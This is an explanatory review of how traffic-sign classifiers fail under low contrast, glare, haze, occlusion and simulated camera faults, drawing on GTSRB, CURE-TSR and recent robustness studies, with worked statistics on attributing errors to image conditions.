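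The team reported that the committee was significantly better than the best person (McNemar's test, p = 0.014). However, this test treats each image as independent, and the test set contains 30 images of each sign. The committee led by about 30 images, so a different draw of one or two signs could have reversed the ranking.

Networks have since improved on the committee's score, though there was little room left. Yildiz, Meng and Swash (2026), in *Optimizing AI-Based Traffic Sign Recognition in Electric Vehicles with GELU-Activated CNNs*, report 99.75% on the official test set, or about 32 errors. *Advancing Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) reports 98.9% for its own network and quotes 99.86% for another team's, which would be about 18 errors if the 99.86% refers to the official test images.

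With so few errors left, GTSRB can hardly rank good classifiers any more. Repeated use of the same test set makes small differences even less reliable. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues report in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* that some entrants in the first round of the competition submitted many slightly different versions of their programs to the leaderboard. The organisers had to limit each team to ten submissions, because tuning a program to the test images inflates its score. They used fresh images for the final, but researchers have now been comparing networks on those same 421 signs for 15 years.

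The paper by Yildiz and colleagues also suggests how much splitting by image can inflate a network's measured accuracy. They held back a random 20% of the training images for validation, so most of those images showed the same physical signs as images left in the training data. Their best network's error rate was 0.01% on the held-back images and 0.25% on the official test set, 25 times as high. The official test signs may be harder, but this overlap more likely explains most of the gap.

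### Errors by sign family

Stallkamp and colleagues sorted the 43 classes into six families and computed the accuracy for each family. The random forest in the table is an older method that chooses the class by a vote of 500 decision trees.

| Correct answers (%) | Speed limits | Other prohibitions | End of restriction | Mandatory | Danger | Unique signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 99.47 | 99.93 | 99.72 | 99.89 | 99.07 | 99.22 |
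| Best person | 98.32 | 99.87 | 98.89 | 100.00 | 99.21 | 100.00 |
| Average person | 97.63 | 99.93 | 98.89 | 99.72 | 98.67 | 100.00 |
| Multi-scale network | 98.61 | 99.87 | 94.44 | 97.18 | 98.03 | 98.63 |
| Random forest | 95.95 | 99.13 | 87.50 | 99.27 | 92.08 | 98.73 |

They also drew a confusion matrix for each method, placing the classes of a family next to each other so that each family forms a square block on the diagonal. In every matrix except the multi-scale network's, the errors cluster in the speed-limit block and the danger block. The classifiers mostly mistook one speed limit for another or one warning triangle for another, so they had recognised the sign's shape but not the number or icon inside it. This is the pattern to expect if broad features such as a red rim outlast thin ones such as the stroke of a digit.

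A cluster of errors shows which classes the network chose by mistake, but not that the family is unusually hard. The committee misread 0.53% of speed limits, almost the same as its average of 0.54% over all signs. Danger signs were harder for it, at 0.93%. The best person found speed limits harder than average, misreading 1.68% of them compared with 0.78% of all signs.

Some patterns in a confusion matrix are unrelated to image quality. A simple linear classifier that the organisers included for comparison mistook all kinds of round signs for speed limits. Stallkamp and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which a third of all images show speed limits. The random forest, which had about the same overall accuracy, did not have this bias because each of its trees learned from a different random sample of the images.

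Some confusions in a matrix are also more dangerous than others. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades every possible confusion in GTSRB from 0 to 2. Mistaking a 20 limit for a 30 gets a 1, and mistaking it for a 50 gets a 2. Mistaking a 30 for an 80 also gets a 2. So does mistaking an 80 for a 30, presumably because a car that suddenly slows to 30 on a fast road is a hazard too. A team with little time could start with the cells that have both many errors and a high grade.

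### The images behind the errors

Stallkamp and colleagues then looked at every image that the committee or the best person had got wrong. One physical sign, a yellow diamond that marks a priority road, accounted for more than 15% of the committee's errors, or at least 11 images. The committee misread about half of this sign's images, the ones so overexposed that the yellow centre had mostly disappeared through the clipping described earlier. People rarely have trouble with this sign because no other has its shape. This sign also helps explain why the committee reached only 99.22% on the unique signs, while the best person made no mistakes on them.

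A few more errors came from occlusion, which the team takes to include reflections and graffiti. Two came from careless annotation, which had left the sign off-centre in the crop. People found all of these images easy.

The best person made quite different errors, more than 70% of them on speed-limit signs, mostly in small crops where the digits ran together. Most of the others were on danger signs with similar icons. At low resolution, an exclamation mark and a traffic light both look like a vertical bar, and a winding road and a leaping deer both look like a diagonal black band. The best person made no errors on signs larger than 45 pixels, and the volunteers as a group made none above 75 pixels.

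The networks and the older programs, by contrast, got worse again on the largest crops. The team suspects motion blur and double images, since a nearby sign moves quickly across the picture. They also note that few crops are that large, so one misread sign can noticeably lower the accuracy at that size.

The committee and the best person had nearly the same accuracy, but more resolution would have helped the person most, while the committee needed better exposure or more training with overexposed signs. The confusion matrices alone could not have revealed this difference. Bright light on one sign caused a few errors in the priority-road row of the committee's matrix, but someone reading only that row might conclude that the class is hard or has too few training images.

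### From a list of errors to a cause

To find out whether low contrast or occlusion causes errors, a researcher needs to add information that the matrix lacks, which takes four steps.

1. List the cells off the diagonal that hold the most errors, or the most dangerous ones.
2. Look at the images in those cells. The competition website made this easy once the submission deadline had passed, when entrants could see a list of their misclassified images along with the matrix.
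3. Tag each image with its condition, for example clear, low-contrast or occluded. The correctly classified images need tags as well.
4. For each condition, divide the number of errors by the number of test images in that condition.

Studies often stop after the second step, because a page of dark or half-covered signs seems like enough proof. But if a network makes 100 errors on a test set of 10,000 images, and 30 of those errors are on occluded signs, whether occlusion is to blame depends on how many of the 10,000 signs are occluded.

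| Occluded images in the test set | Error rate on occluded images | Error rate on all others |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 / 500 = 6.0% | 70 / 9,500 = 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 30 / 3,000 = 1.0% | 70 / 7,000 = 1.0% |

If 500 images are occluded, the network is about eight times as likely to fail on an occluded sign as on another, and training it on covered signs is a sensible remedy. But if 3,000 are occluded, it fails equally often on both, and occlusion doesn't explain the failures. The 30 pictures of covered signs can't show which is the case.

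The same calculation can be written as a formula:

error rate on occluded images = (share of errors that are occluded × overall error rate) / share of all images that are occluded.

In the first case this is 0.30 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.06. The first number comes from inspecting the errors and the second from the accuracy. Only the third requires tagging correctly classified images, and a random sample is usually enough to estimate it. If 20 images in a sample of 400 are occluded, the true share is probably between 3% and 7%, which puts the error rate on occluded images between about 4% and 10%. This range is narrow enough to rule out the second case.

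The person who assigns the tags should not know which images the network misclassified. Otherwise they may count a little dirt on the sign's rim as occlusion only when the network misclassified the image. Tagging by hand is slow, and a later section describes an attempt to automate it for occlusion.

Even a large difference in error rate between two conditions may have another cause. In haze, distant signs tend to be faint, but they are also small, which raises the error rate by itself. A fair comparison is between faint and clear signs of similar size and from the same family.

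Stallkamp and colleagues inspected the committee's errors but didn't count how often overexposure, reflections and graffiti occurred in the whole test set. Their study therefore shows that these conditions caused some errors, but not how much each one raises the risk of error.

### Thirty images of one sign

The calculation is also less reliable when a test set contains many images of each sign. The 30 errors on occluded signs in the example could come from 30 different signs or from 30 images of one sign behind a branch. The error rate is 6% either way. But if every sign contributes 30 images, the 500 occluded images show only about 17 signs, and in the second case the network failed on one of them.

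Statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent images a group is worth. With m images per sign, n images are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between errors on images of the same sign. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the network always gets either all of a sign's images right or all of them wrong. For the overexposed priority-road sign, where about half of the images failed, the truth lay somewhere in between. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 500 images are worth about 32. The margin of error around the 6% then grows from about 2 percentage points to about 8, so the result no longer shows that occluded signs are harder than the rest.

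A simpler precaution is to report how many physical signs the errors come from. Researchers can also measure how much the error rates vary by drawing whole signs at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the rates a thousand times. This is hard with the official GTSRB test set because the organisers shuffled its images to prevent entrants from inferring a sign's class from neighbouring images. The training images are still grouped by track.

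### Recent studies that blame light or occlusion

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 attribute a network's errors or gains to the condition of the signs. Yildiz and colleagues compared the usual activation function, ReLU, with two others in otherwise identical networks. They recommend GELU, which multiplies a number x by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than x. GELU turns an input of −0.5 into −0.15, whereas ReLU turns it into 0. They credit GELU in their abstract with improvements "particularly under challenging conditions such as occlusion and low lighting".

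This idea is reasonable, since a function without a hard cut-off could preserve some of the weak responses that a faint sign produces. The paper supports it with a confusion matrix for each function over the whole test set and pictures of the networks' internal values for a sample image. Accuracy was 99.75% with GELU and 99.61% with ReLU, a difference of about 18 images, which is fewer than the benchmark has of a single sign. The paper doesn't report separate results for dark or covered signs, so readers can't tell whether those 18 images were dark, covered or clear.

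In *Traffic Sign Classification Under Varying Lighting Conditions in the Philippines*, Tomas, Legaspi and colleagues (2026) photographed signs of seven classes in Metro Manila and trained several networks on the images. One, a ResNet50 pretrained on GTSRB, scored 96.43%. The team examined its confusion matrix and the images it misclassified, and found that most of those involving stop signs and 60 speed-limit signs were extremely underexposed.

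They already had the image counts needed for the fourth step. They had sorted the images into brightness bands, each 20 levels wide on the camera's scale of 0 to 255, and built a test set with about the same number of images in each band. They could have calculated an error rate for each band by sorting the errors the same way, but the paper doesn't report these rates. Their explanation may well be right. If all 13 bands were equally full, images with an average brightness below 40 would make up about 15% of the test set. If those images also produced half of the errors, the network would have failed on about 12% of them and 2% of the others.

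The team's other experiment is better evidence that darkness caused many of the errors. They used a program called Zero-DCE to brighten images whose average brightness was below 40, in both training and testing. The errors halved, and accuracy rose to 98.21%. Brightening didn't help a ResNet50 that had never trained on GTSRB, however. Its accuracy fell from 92.45% to 92.10%, and its recall for pedestrian crossings fell from 86% to 77%. The team suspects that the program amplified background texture along with the sign and altered images that were already bright enough.

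Similarity between signs, another popular explanation for misclassification, accounts for only part of the pattern. In *CNN-Based Road Sign Recognition for Driver Assistance*, Borovčanin and Jukić (2025) report precision and recall for all 43 GTSRB classes. Recall was lowest for the 80 limit, at 96%, and precision was lowest for the bicycle warning, at 95%. They attribute both mainly to resemblance to other signs and leave occlusion and lighting to future work. Resemblance explains why a misread 80 becomes another speed limit, but not why the network misread only 4% of the 80s, since all of them resemble the other limits equally. The misread images must have differed in some other way, such as size, light or angle.

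The way a study splits its images can also undermine a claim about occlusion. In *Enhancing Road Safety through Hybrid CNN Models*, Ali, Turzo and colleagues (2026) combined three networks, reached 99% on GTSRB and described the combination as more robust to changes in light and partial occlusion. They pooled the whole collection and put a random 80% of the images into training. For each test image of a partly covered sign, the training set therefore has about 23 other images of the same physical sign, most of them probably showing the same obstacle in nearly the same place. Success on that test image is weak evidence that the networks could read a new sign behind a new obstacle.

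Low contrast can also make a system fail before the classifier runs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested a complete recognition system on a small in-car computer and found that the detector was the weak point on dark rural roads. Once the detector had found a sign, the classifier usually identified it correctly. GTSRB can't reveal such failures because people marked its signs by hand. In a car, a sign the detector misses produces no crop, so it doesn't appear in the classifier's confusion matrix.

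## Signs darkened, bleached and hazed in fixed steps

CURE-TSR ("CURE" stands for "Challenging Unreal and Real Environments") is a public collection of traffic-sign crops. Unlike the German benchmark, it labels every image with the type and strength of its damage. Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) built it by damaging video in software, so the same sign appears clean and at five levels of darkness, haze or blur. If accuracy drops from one level to the next, the damage must be the cause, because the sign, its size and the viewing angle stay the same.

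### How the team made the images

The collection has 2,206,106 crops in 14 classes. Some come from video of Belgian roads and the rest from virtual streets made with Unreal Engine 4, a game engine. The team used a video-effects program to add 12 types of damage. Five lower the contrast: darkening, overexposure, haze, shadow and loss of colour. The others are two kinds of blur, noise, rain, snow, lens dirt and codec errors (faults in video compression). The virtual signs have no haze version.

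Most of the two million images are altered copies. The real part of the collection comes from 10,626 undamaged crops, 7,292 for training and 3,334 for testing. Each test crop appears at five levels of each of 12 types of damage, which makes 200,040 damaged test images of the same signs.

CURE-TSR groups all speed limits into a single class, so a network can classify a speed-limit sign correctly without recognizing the number. The dataset therefore can't show whether darkness or haze makes a network mistake a 30 for an 80. Some other classes, such as "no left" and "no right", do differ only in their symbols.

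The team set the five levels by eye, so level 3 haze and level 3 darkening aren't physically equivalent. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019), which covers the full pictures the crops were taken from, reports that level 1 doesn't visibly affect the signs, while level 5 makes small and distant ones nearly impossible to see.

The team set an exposure filter to −1, −3, −5, −7 and −9 for darkening, and to the same positive values for overexposure. If these are photographic stops, each of which halves or doubles the light, the strongest darkening leaves 1/512 of it. On the usual 0–255 scale for image files, the white background of a clean speed-limit sign would fall from 200 to 4 and the black digits from 20 to 0, so a small difference would survive. Overexposure is harsher, because the digits would reach 243 against a background clipped at 255 at level 4 (+7), and both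 would be 255 at level 5 (+9), leaving a blank disc.

### Which damage hurt most

Temel and colleagues trained seven classifiers on the undamaged real crops and tested them on the damaged ones. Six were older methods that used grey values, colours or histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges. The seventh was a small convolutional network with two filter layers and two fully connected layers.

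| Damage | Effect on accuracy as the level rose |
|---|---|
| Darkening | Fell by a few percent at most |
| Shadow | Fell slightly |
| Haze | Fairly steady for the convolutional network, steady decline for HOG |
| Loss of colour | Fell by at least 10% for colour and HOG methods, unchanged for grey-value methods |
| Overexposure | Fell by at least 27% for every method |
| Lens blur and Gaussian blur | Fell by at least 27% for every method |
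| Noise | Fairly even decline for the convolutional network and HOG |

Codec errors did the most harm, with a drop of at least 46% at level 5. Temel and colleagues conclude that the worst distortions remove or displace the sign's structure. Overexposure and blur both do this, because clipping erases strokes and blur smears them into their surroundings, while darkening only makes them fainter. The shadows were vertical stripes across the whole picture, so part of a sign usually stayed in the light.

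Colour loss matters less to a classifier that relies on edges. *Semantically Interpretable and Controllable Filter Sets* (2019) tested one on the same 3,334 signs using only its edge filters, and its accuracy stayed steady as the colour faded.

The mild effect of darkening depends on a step before classification, in which the team divided each image by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. For example, a two-pixel image with white ground at 200 and a digit at 20 has a length of 201, so the pixels become 0.995 and 0.0995. At a tenth of the light, the pixels are 20 and 2 and the length is 20.1, so the results are the same. Fog is different because it adds light. If it changes the pixels to 130 and 110, they become 0.76 and 0.65 after division, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.90 to 0.12. The team also subtracted a mean and divided by a standard deviation.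 If these were calculated separately for each image, they would remove the effect of fog too, but the paper doesn't specify this.

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) found much larger losses on the same images. A network trained in the ordinary way on bright CURE-TSR images classified only 47.6% of the dark ones correctly. Haze was the most harmful of the four types in the paper's main experiment, although the 2017 network had classified hazy signs fairly well. Differences in how the networks rescale their input could explain both disagreements, though neither paper tests this. A small loss from darkness in one network may therefore not carry over to another that rescales its input differently.

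### Training on damaged signs

Temel and colleagues tried to improve accuracy by training on damaged images. They first picked 20 large real crops per class and added 3,080 damaged versions of them to the training set, but average accuracy fell by 0.45%. Adding 3,080 damaged crops from the virtual streets instead improved accuracy in 72 of the 84 combinations of classifier and damage type. The convolutional network gained 2.2% on average, with gains of 3.5% in haze, 3.2% with loss of colour, 3.0% in shadow and 2.6% in darkness, but only 0.5% with overexposure.

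The team credits the variety of the virtual images, which brought new angles and lighting. The real copies all came from 20 crops per class that were already in the training set, while the virtual ones came from 220 different crops per class. The experiment therefore doesn't show that virtual signs are better than real ones, and 220 different real crops might have worked as well or better. The network also improved on hazed signs, even though the virtual training images included no haze. The team attributes this to the similarity of haze to blur and overexposure, but a general benefit from more varied training images would also explain it.

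In another experiment, randomly mirroring the training images lowered accuracy by 6.78%. The classifier more often confused "no parking", which has one diagonal bar, and "no stopping", which has two crossed bars. Mirroring reverses the diagonal on a "no parking" sign, so the classifier learned a pattern for that class with both diagonals.

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* replaces hand-made damage with a second network that learns what the damage looks like. This generator studies clean and damaged images without needing labels or matching pairs, then turns any clean image x into a damaged one, G(x, δ). The eight numbers in δ control the result, for instance how thick the haze is. For each step of training, the method tries ten random values of δ, keeps the one with the highest loss and trains the classifier on the result along with the clean original. In short, it searches for the weights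 w that minimise the average of

max over δ of loss(G(x, δ), y; w),

where y is the true class.

In the main test, the generator was trained only on levels 0 and 2, and the classifier was then tested on levels 3 to 5. The comparison network had an advantage because it was trained on labelled images from both levels.

| Correct answers (%) | Ordinary, level 3 | Ordinary, level 4 | Ordinary, level 5 | Generator, level 3 | Generator, level 4 | Generator, level 5 |
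|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | 55.2 | 54.0 | 47.5 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.1 |
| Loss of colour | 87.9 | 85.1 | 78.8 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 89.4 |
| Snow | 86.5 | 74.8 | 60.9 | 88.0 | 77.8 | 70.7 |
| Rain | 72.7 | 71.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 | 78.7 | 74.8 |

Training on mild haze did little to prepare the ordinary network for thick haze, while the generator added 22.6 points at level 5. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, reports that the methods did almost equally well at level 2 and that the gap between them grew as the haze thickened, so a test on mild haze alone would not have shown the difference.

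General-purpose augmentation can be worse than none. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared the generator method with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each image. They trained a small convolutional network five times with each method. In the heaviest rain, the network scored 57.9% with no augmentation and 29.7% with AugMix. The AugMix network was also badly overconfident. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 54.6 points, which implies an average confidence of about 84% if it was overconfident throughout. The team left out a part of AugMix that rewards consistent answers across copies, so the full method might do better.

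Training on stronger damage did not always improve accuracy. On level 5 rain, the best network scored 62.8% with a generator trained on level 5 rain and 70.2% with one trained on level 2. In snow, level 5 training had a small advantage at the highest level. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that the best strength depends on the type of damage, so a developer has to test several.

### Correcting the contrast of an image

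Instead of preparing the network for faint signs, software can strengthen the image before the network receives it. The simplest correction is histogram stretching. It picks a dark value a and a bright value b, and spreads the range between them over the whole scale:

y = 255 · (x − a) / (b − a).

For the foggy sign, with digits at 110 and ground at 130, setting a = 110 and b = 130 moves the digits to 0 and the ground to 255. If b were set to the brightest pixel instead, a single glint at 255 would leave the ground at only 35, so programs usually ignore the darkest and brightest 1% of pixels. The stretch in this example multiplies every difference in brightness, including noise, by 12.75, far above Mali's limit of 2.7.

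Histogram equalisation uses the number of pixels at each brightness instead of two end points. It replaces each value by 255 times the share of pixels that are equally dark or darker. Suppose a hazy crop has 100 pixels:

| Part of the crop | Pixels | Old value | Share at or below | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 20 | 110 | 20% | 51 |
| Rim | 20 | 120 | 40% | 102 |
| Ground | 50 | 130 | 90% | 230 |
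| Sky behind the sign | 10 | 240 | 100% | 255 |

Equalisation widens the gap between the digits and the sign's background from 20 to 179 brightness levels, while the sky, which had stood out most, ends up only 25 levels above the background. Ordinary stretching could not have done this, because the bright sky would have fixed the upper end of the range. But equalisation divides the brightness scale according to pixel count, so if a dark hedge fills 60% of the crop, 60% of the scale goes to differences between its leaves.

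A single curve for the whole crop also fails when a shadow crosses the sign. Contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE) divides the image into tiles, computes a separate curve for each, and blends the curves of neighbouring tiles to avoid seams. The shaded and sunlit parts of the sign then each get a suitable correction.

The contrast limit in CLAHE reduces how much noise is amplified in flat areas. Suppose noise has spread a tile of 100 blank pixels evenly over five neighbouring brightness levels, with 20 pixels at each. Plain equalisation would turn each one-step difference into 51 steps. CLAHE cuts every bar of the histogram at a limit, say 2 pixels, and spreads the 90 surplus pixels over all 256 levels, so each one-step difference becomes about 6 steps. The limit must be high enough to bring out faint digits but low enough to keep noise from turning into texture. *Comparing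 Performance of Preprocessing Techniques for Traffic Sign Recognition Using a HOG-SVM* (2025) adjusts CLAHE for each image according to the standard deviation of its brightness. The study uses an older type of classifier, so its results may not carry over to convolutional networks.

Local contrast normalisation works around each pixel instead of in tiles. Trabelsi and Nouri (2025), in *A New Hybrid Approach Based on Discrete Wavelet Transform and Deep Learning*, give the formula for a version inside a network:

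y = (x − μ) / √(c + σ²),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in a small window and c is a constant. Consider a window that is half digit and half ground, and set c to 100. On the clear sign, μ is 110 and σ is 90, so the two halves become −0.99 and +0.99. On the foggy sign, μ is 120 and σ is 10, and they become −0.71 and +0.71. The original gap was nine times as large on the clear sign, but after normalisation the two signs look similar to the network. In a blank window with noise of 2 steps, typical values are only ±0.20. If c were 0, they would be ±1, as strong as a real stroke.

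The committee of networks that won in 2011 combined several of these corrections. Cireşan, Meier, Masci and Schmidhuber trained 25 networks, five on the original crops and five on each of four adjusted versions. The adjustments were stretching, equalisation, equalisation by tiles, and a filter that subtracts a heavily blurred copy of the image from a lightly blurred one. This filter brings out edges and removes the uniform brightness that fog adds. The committee averaged the outputs of all 25 networks, so if one correction ruined a crop, the networks trained on the other versions could compensate.

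Averaging many networks usually raises accuracy even without any corrections, so we can't tell from the committee's score how much the adjusted versions contributed. Stallkamp and colleagues found an overexposed priority-road sign among the committee's errors. The adjustments did not help the committee classify it correctly, because the yellow had been lost to clipping and was missing from all five versions.

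### Varying the contrast during training

Brightness and contrast augmentation leaves the camera image alone and varies the training images instead. For each copy, the program draws a random contrast factor α and a random shift β and computes

x′ = α · (x − m) + m + β,

where m is the mean of the image. It then clips the result to the range from 0 to 255. With m = 110, α = 0.11 and β = 10, the clean sign's values of 200 and 20 become 130 and 110, the same as in fog. Augmentation costs nothing in the car, whereas a correction has to run on every crop.

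The copies should also receive fresh noise. Dimming a daytime photograph to a tenth of its brightness also shrinks its noise to a tenth, say from 3 steps to 0.3. When a camera collects less light in real darkness, its noise doesn't shrink nearly as much as the signal. Without added noise, the network trains on dark signs that are unrealistically clean.

Classifiers trained on low-contrast signs can also fail on high-contrast ones. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* reports that a network trained on low-contrast images from the German benchmark classified only 44.5% of high-contrast images correctly. Adding generated variations of the training images raised this to 69.4%. High contrast normally makes signs easier to classify, so the failure came from the mismatch between training and test images. Night and fog images alone would therefore be a poor training set for a car that also drives on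 sunny days.

### Night and glare on real roads

The best-documented recent test of brightening on classifiers is the Philippine study by Tomas and colleagues, in which it halved the errors of one network and slightly harmed another. Their program, Zero-DCE, is a small network that chooses a brightening curve for each pixel. In its published form, the curve is

y = x + a·x·(1 − x),

with x between 0 and 1, and the program applies it several times. With a = 1 and three rounds, a dim sign's ground rises from 20 to 122 on the camera scale and its digits from 2 to 16. The gap grows from 18 steps to about 107, and nothing clips, because the curve flattens near white.

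The test set has only about 1,000 images, so the harm to the first network amounts to three or four images. The gain for the network pretrained on German signs, about 18 images, is more convincing but comes from seven classes in one metropolitan area. Brightening raised the first network's recall from 86% to 93% on the 60 speed limit but lowered it on pedestrian crossings. The paper contradicts itself on whether the program brightened all of that network's images or only the dark ones, so the team's explanation for the losses is hard to check.

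All of these networks were trained with random brightness changes, yet without Zero-DCE, many of their errors were on very dark images. Ordinary brightness augmentation was evidently not enough, perhaps because its range was too narrow. Even the best network failed on some dark signs after brightening, and the team found that noise had replaced the signs' details.

Other recent work on night driving uses images taken at night. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) presents real night-time images in 41 classes, including some for objects that only look like signs. Models trained on daytime images failed on them, and training on the night images restored their performance. Night also affects detection, which comes before classification. Aldoski and Koren (2025), as summarised by Tomas and colleagues, found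 that a detector missed at night 10% of the signs it had found by day.

The main evidence on glare also concerns detectors. *GLARE* (2022) gathers 2,157 images of signs in strong sunlight from 33 dashcam videos of American roads. Detectors were scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses signs, reports false ones or draws its rectangles loosely. Several leading detectors of the time averaged 19.4 on these images, and 42.3 after training on glare. The second score is still low, and some of the remaining failures may be unavoidable because no training can restore a clipped symbol. The figures also depend on a small number of roads and sun positions, since the images come from only 33 videos.

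### Whether simulated darkness and haze are realistic

Simulated damage differs from real damage in ways that affect a classifier. As described above, software darkening reduces the noise along with the brightness of the sign, which probably helps explain why dividing by the image's length worked so well in CURE-TSR. It also dims the whole picture evenly, whereas at night headlights make a reflective sign stand out against a black background.

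Real haze depends on distance. The standard formula for it is

x = t·J + (1 − t)·A, with t = exp(−k·d),

where J is the clear image, A the brightness of the haze, d the distance and k the density of the haze. For the foggy sign, t is 0.11 and A is about 121. When the car has covered half the distance to the sign, t rises to 0.33, and the gap between digits and ground grows from 20 steps to 60. A sign in real haze therefore becomes much clearer as the car approaches. Temel and colleagues imitated this by repositioning the haze by hand in every frame, which gives an impression of depth but not a measured one.

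*Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019), by the dataset's makers, shows their simulated rain, snow, haze and noise next to real images from other sources. Readers can judge whether the effects look right, but images that look alike to people can still differ in noise or fine texture that changes a network's output.

Some evidence suggests that a model of darkness learned from one dataset can help on another. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* trained a generator on bright and dark photographs from the German benchmark, then used it to augment bright CURE-TSR images. Accuracy on dark CURE-TSR images rose from 47.6% to 73.0%. However, this was transfer from real photographs to an artificial test, and a carmaker that trains on simulated darkness needs transfer from artificial images to real ones.

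*YOLO-LLTS* (2025) tested a sign detector on simulated and real night images. A network called CycleGAN made the simulated images from daytime pictures in a Chinese and a German collection. The real images were 500 from an existing collection and a newly photographed set of 3,276 training and 786 test images. The team collected the new set because, in its view, converted daytime pictures "cannot accurately assess" performance at night. The simulated and real images show different signs in different places, so a difference in scores between them could also come from the signs. A cleaner test would be to photograph the same signs by day and by night, darken the daytime pictures in software, and compare the confusion matrices for the darkened and real night pictures.

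## Simulated camera faults and recognition over several frames

A camera fault can make a clean, fully visible sign appear faint or partly hidden in the image the classifier receives. Lenses crack, mist over and collect dirt, and sensors lose pixels. A team at the University of Florence used software to add 13 kinds of camera fault to pictures of traffic signs and tested two remedies. In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) classified several frames of a sign together instead of one. In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images that already contained the faults. The doctoral thesis of Atif, the lead researcher, gives the full results of both studies.

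### Thirteen faults in 103 versions

The team used the German benchmark and two smaller collections. The Dataset of Italian Traffic Signs has 623 tracks of 2 to 15 frames, some taken at night or in fog. BelgiumTSC has 2,362 sets of three pictures, each set showing one sign photographed by several cameras at the same moment.

The team took three convolutional networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and retrained them to classify signs: AlexNet, with 8 layers; InceptionV3, with 48; and MobileNetV2, a 53-layer network designed for small computers.

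Most faults come in several versions, 103 in all, and the team applied every version to every image. The table covers the faults most like low contrast or occlusion, plus noise. It gives the accuracy on the most harmful version of each fault, for whichever of the three networks did best.

| Fault | How the team imitated it | German (%) | Italian (%) | Belgian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.4 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
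| Brightness | 8 levels, from almost black to almost white | 59.2 | 35.9 | 32.4 |
| Condensation | 3 pictures of a misted lens, laid over the sign | 97.4 | 93.2 | 98.8 |
| Dirt | 36 pictures of dirt | 97.0 | 84.5 | 97.8 |
| Broken lens | 15 pictures of cracks and scratches | 46.9 | 60.7 | 46.5 |
| Dead pixels | Black lines, or 50 to 1,000 scattered black pixels | 87.5 | 84.9 | 94.0 |
| Ice | 4 pictures of ice crystals | 72.9 | 36.2 | 60.3 |
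| Noise | 9 strengths of speckle | 41.9 | 31.7 | 22.8 |

The other six faults are rain drops, blur, banding, loss of colour, colour fringes and a failure to blend the sensor's red, green and blue pixels.

The effect of a single type of fault varied widely. On the Belgian signs, accuracy was 98.1% with the mildest broken lens and 46.5% with the worst. A crack that misses the symbol has little effect on accuracy, as the leaf calculation would suggest.

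These figures probably understate the danger for speed-limit signs. To make the three collections comparable, the team merged their classes into nine broad groups based on colour, shape and content. The 43 German classes fall into only eight of these groups, so many speed limits must share a group, and mistaking a 30 for an 80 would usually count as correct. The test therefore mostly measures whether a network recognises the broad type of sign, which tends to stay recognisable longest as the image degrades.

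The overlays also differ from real lens damage. The team laid each image of dirt or cracks over the small crop around the sign rather than the full camera frame. A real scratch on the lens is far out of focus, and a distant sign fills only a tiny part of the frame, so the crop would more often look hazy all over than show a sharp crack.

### Training on images with faults

For the first remedy, the team retrained the networks on the original training images and 103 faulty versions of each. They kept the test signs separate.

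Accuracy rose for every fault. On the German signs, the worst result for a broken lens rose from 46.9% to 90.2%, and the worst for brightness rose from 59.2% to 99.0%. Accuracy with condensation, dirt, dead pixels and ice reached 100% in each case. On the Belgian signs, the worst result for a broken lens rose from 46.5% to 99.6%.

Accuracy on clean images rose too. Errors fell from 82 to 0 among 12,570 German images, from 46 to 9 among 1,159 Italian ones and from 7 to 3 among 2,505 Belgian ones. Part of this gain may come from longer training. Every network went through its training set ten times, but the set with faults was at least 50 times as large, so the networks trained on it took at least 50 times as many training steps. A fairer comparison would have given the ordinary networks the same number of steps.

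The results on faulty images have a different weakness. Training and testing used the same 36 pictures of dirt and 15 pictures of cracks. The tests therefore measured how well the networks classify new signs behind dirt they were trained on, not behind the unfamiliar dirt a car will encounter.

A further experiment gives better evidence about unfamiliar damage. Atif and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 on clean Italian signs plus one fault at a time, then tested it on all the other faults. The table again shows accuracy on the worst version of each fault. The fourth column gives accuracy after training on whichever of the 12 other faults helped most, so it is a best case for transfer.

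| Fault in the test (%) | Ordinary training | Trained on this fault | Trained on one other fault (best case) | Trained on all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 29.4 | 45.4 | 36.1 | 45.8 |
| Condensation | 88.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| Dirt | 74.0 | 96.0 | 86.1 | 97.2 |
| Broken lens | 56.9 | 92.5 | 58.8 | 94.9 |
| Dead pixels | 84.9 | 96.7 | 91.6 | 98.4 |
| Ice | 30.4 | 84.5 | 42.8 | 89.4 |
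| Noise | 31.8 | 67.3 | No gain | 65.0 |

Training on one fault helped with another mainly where the two look alike, and not always in both directions. Training on broken-lens images raised accuracy on dirt by 12.1 points, but training on dirt images raised accuracy on broken lenses by 1.9 points at most. Only training on noisy images prepared the network for noise, as Geirhos and colleagues also found with photographs of everyday objects. A carmaker that relies on training with simulated faults therefore needs a fairly complete list of the faults its cameras will develop.

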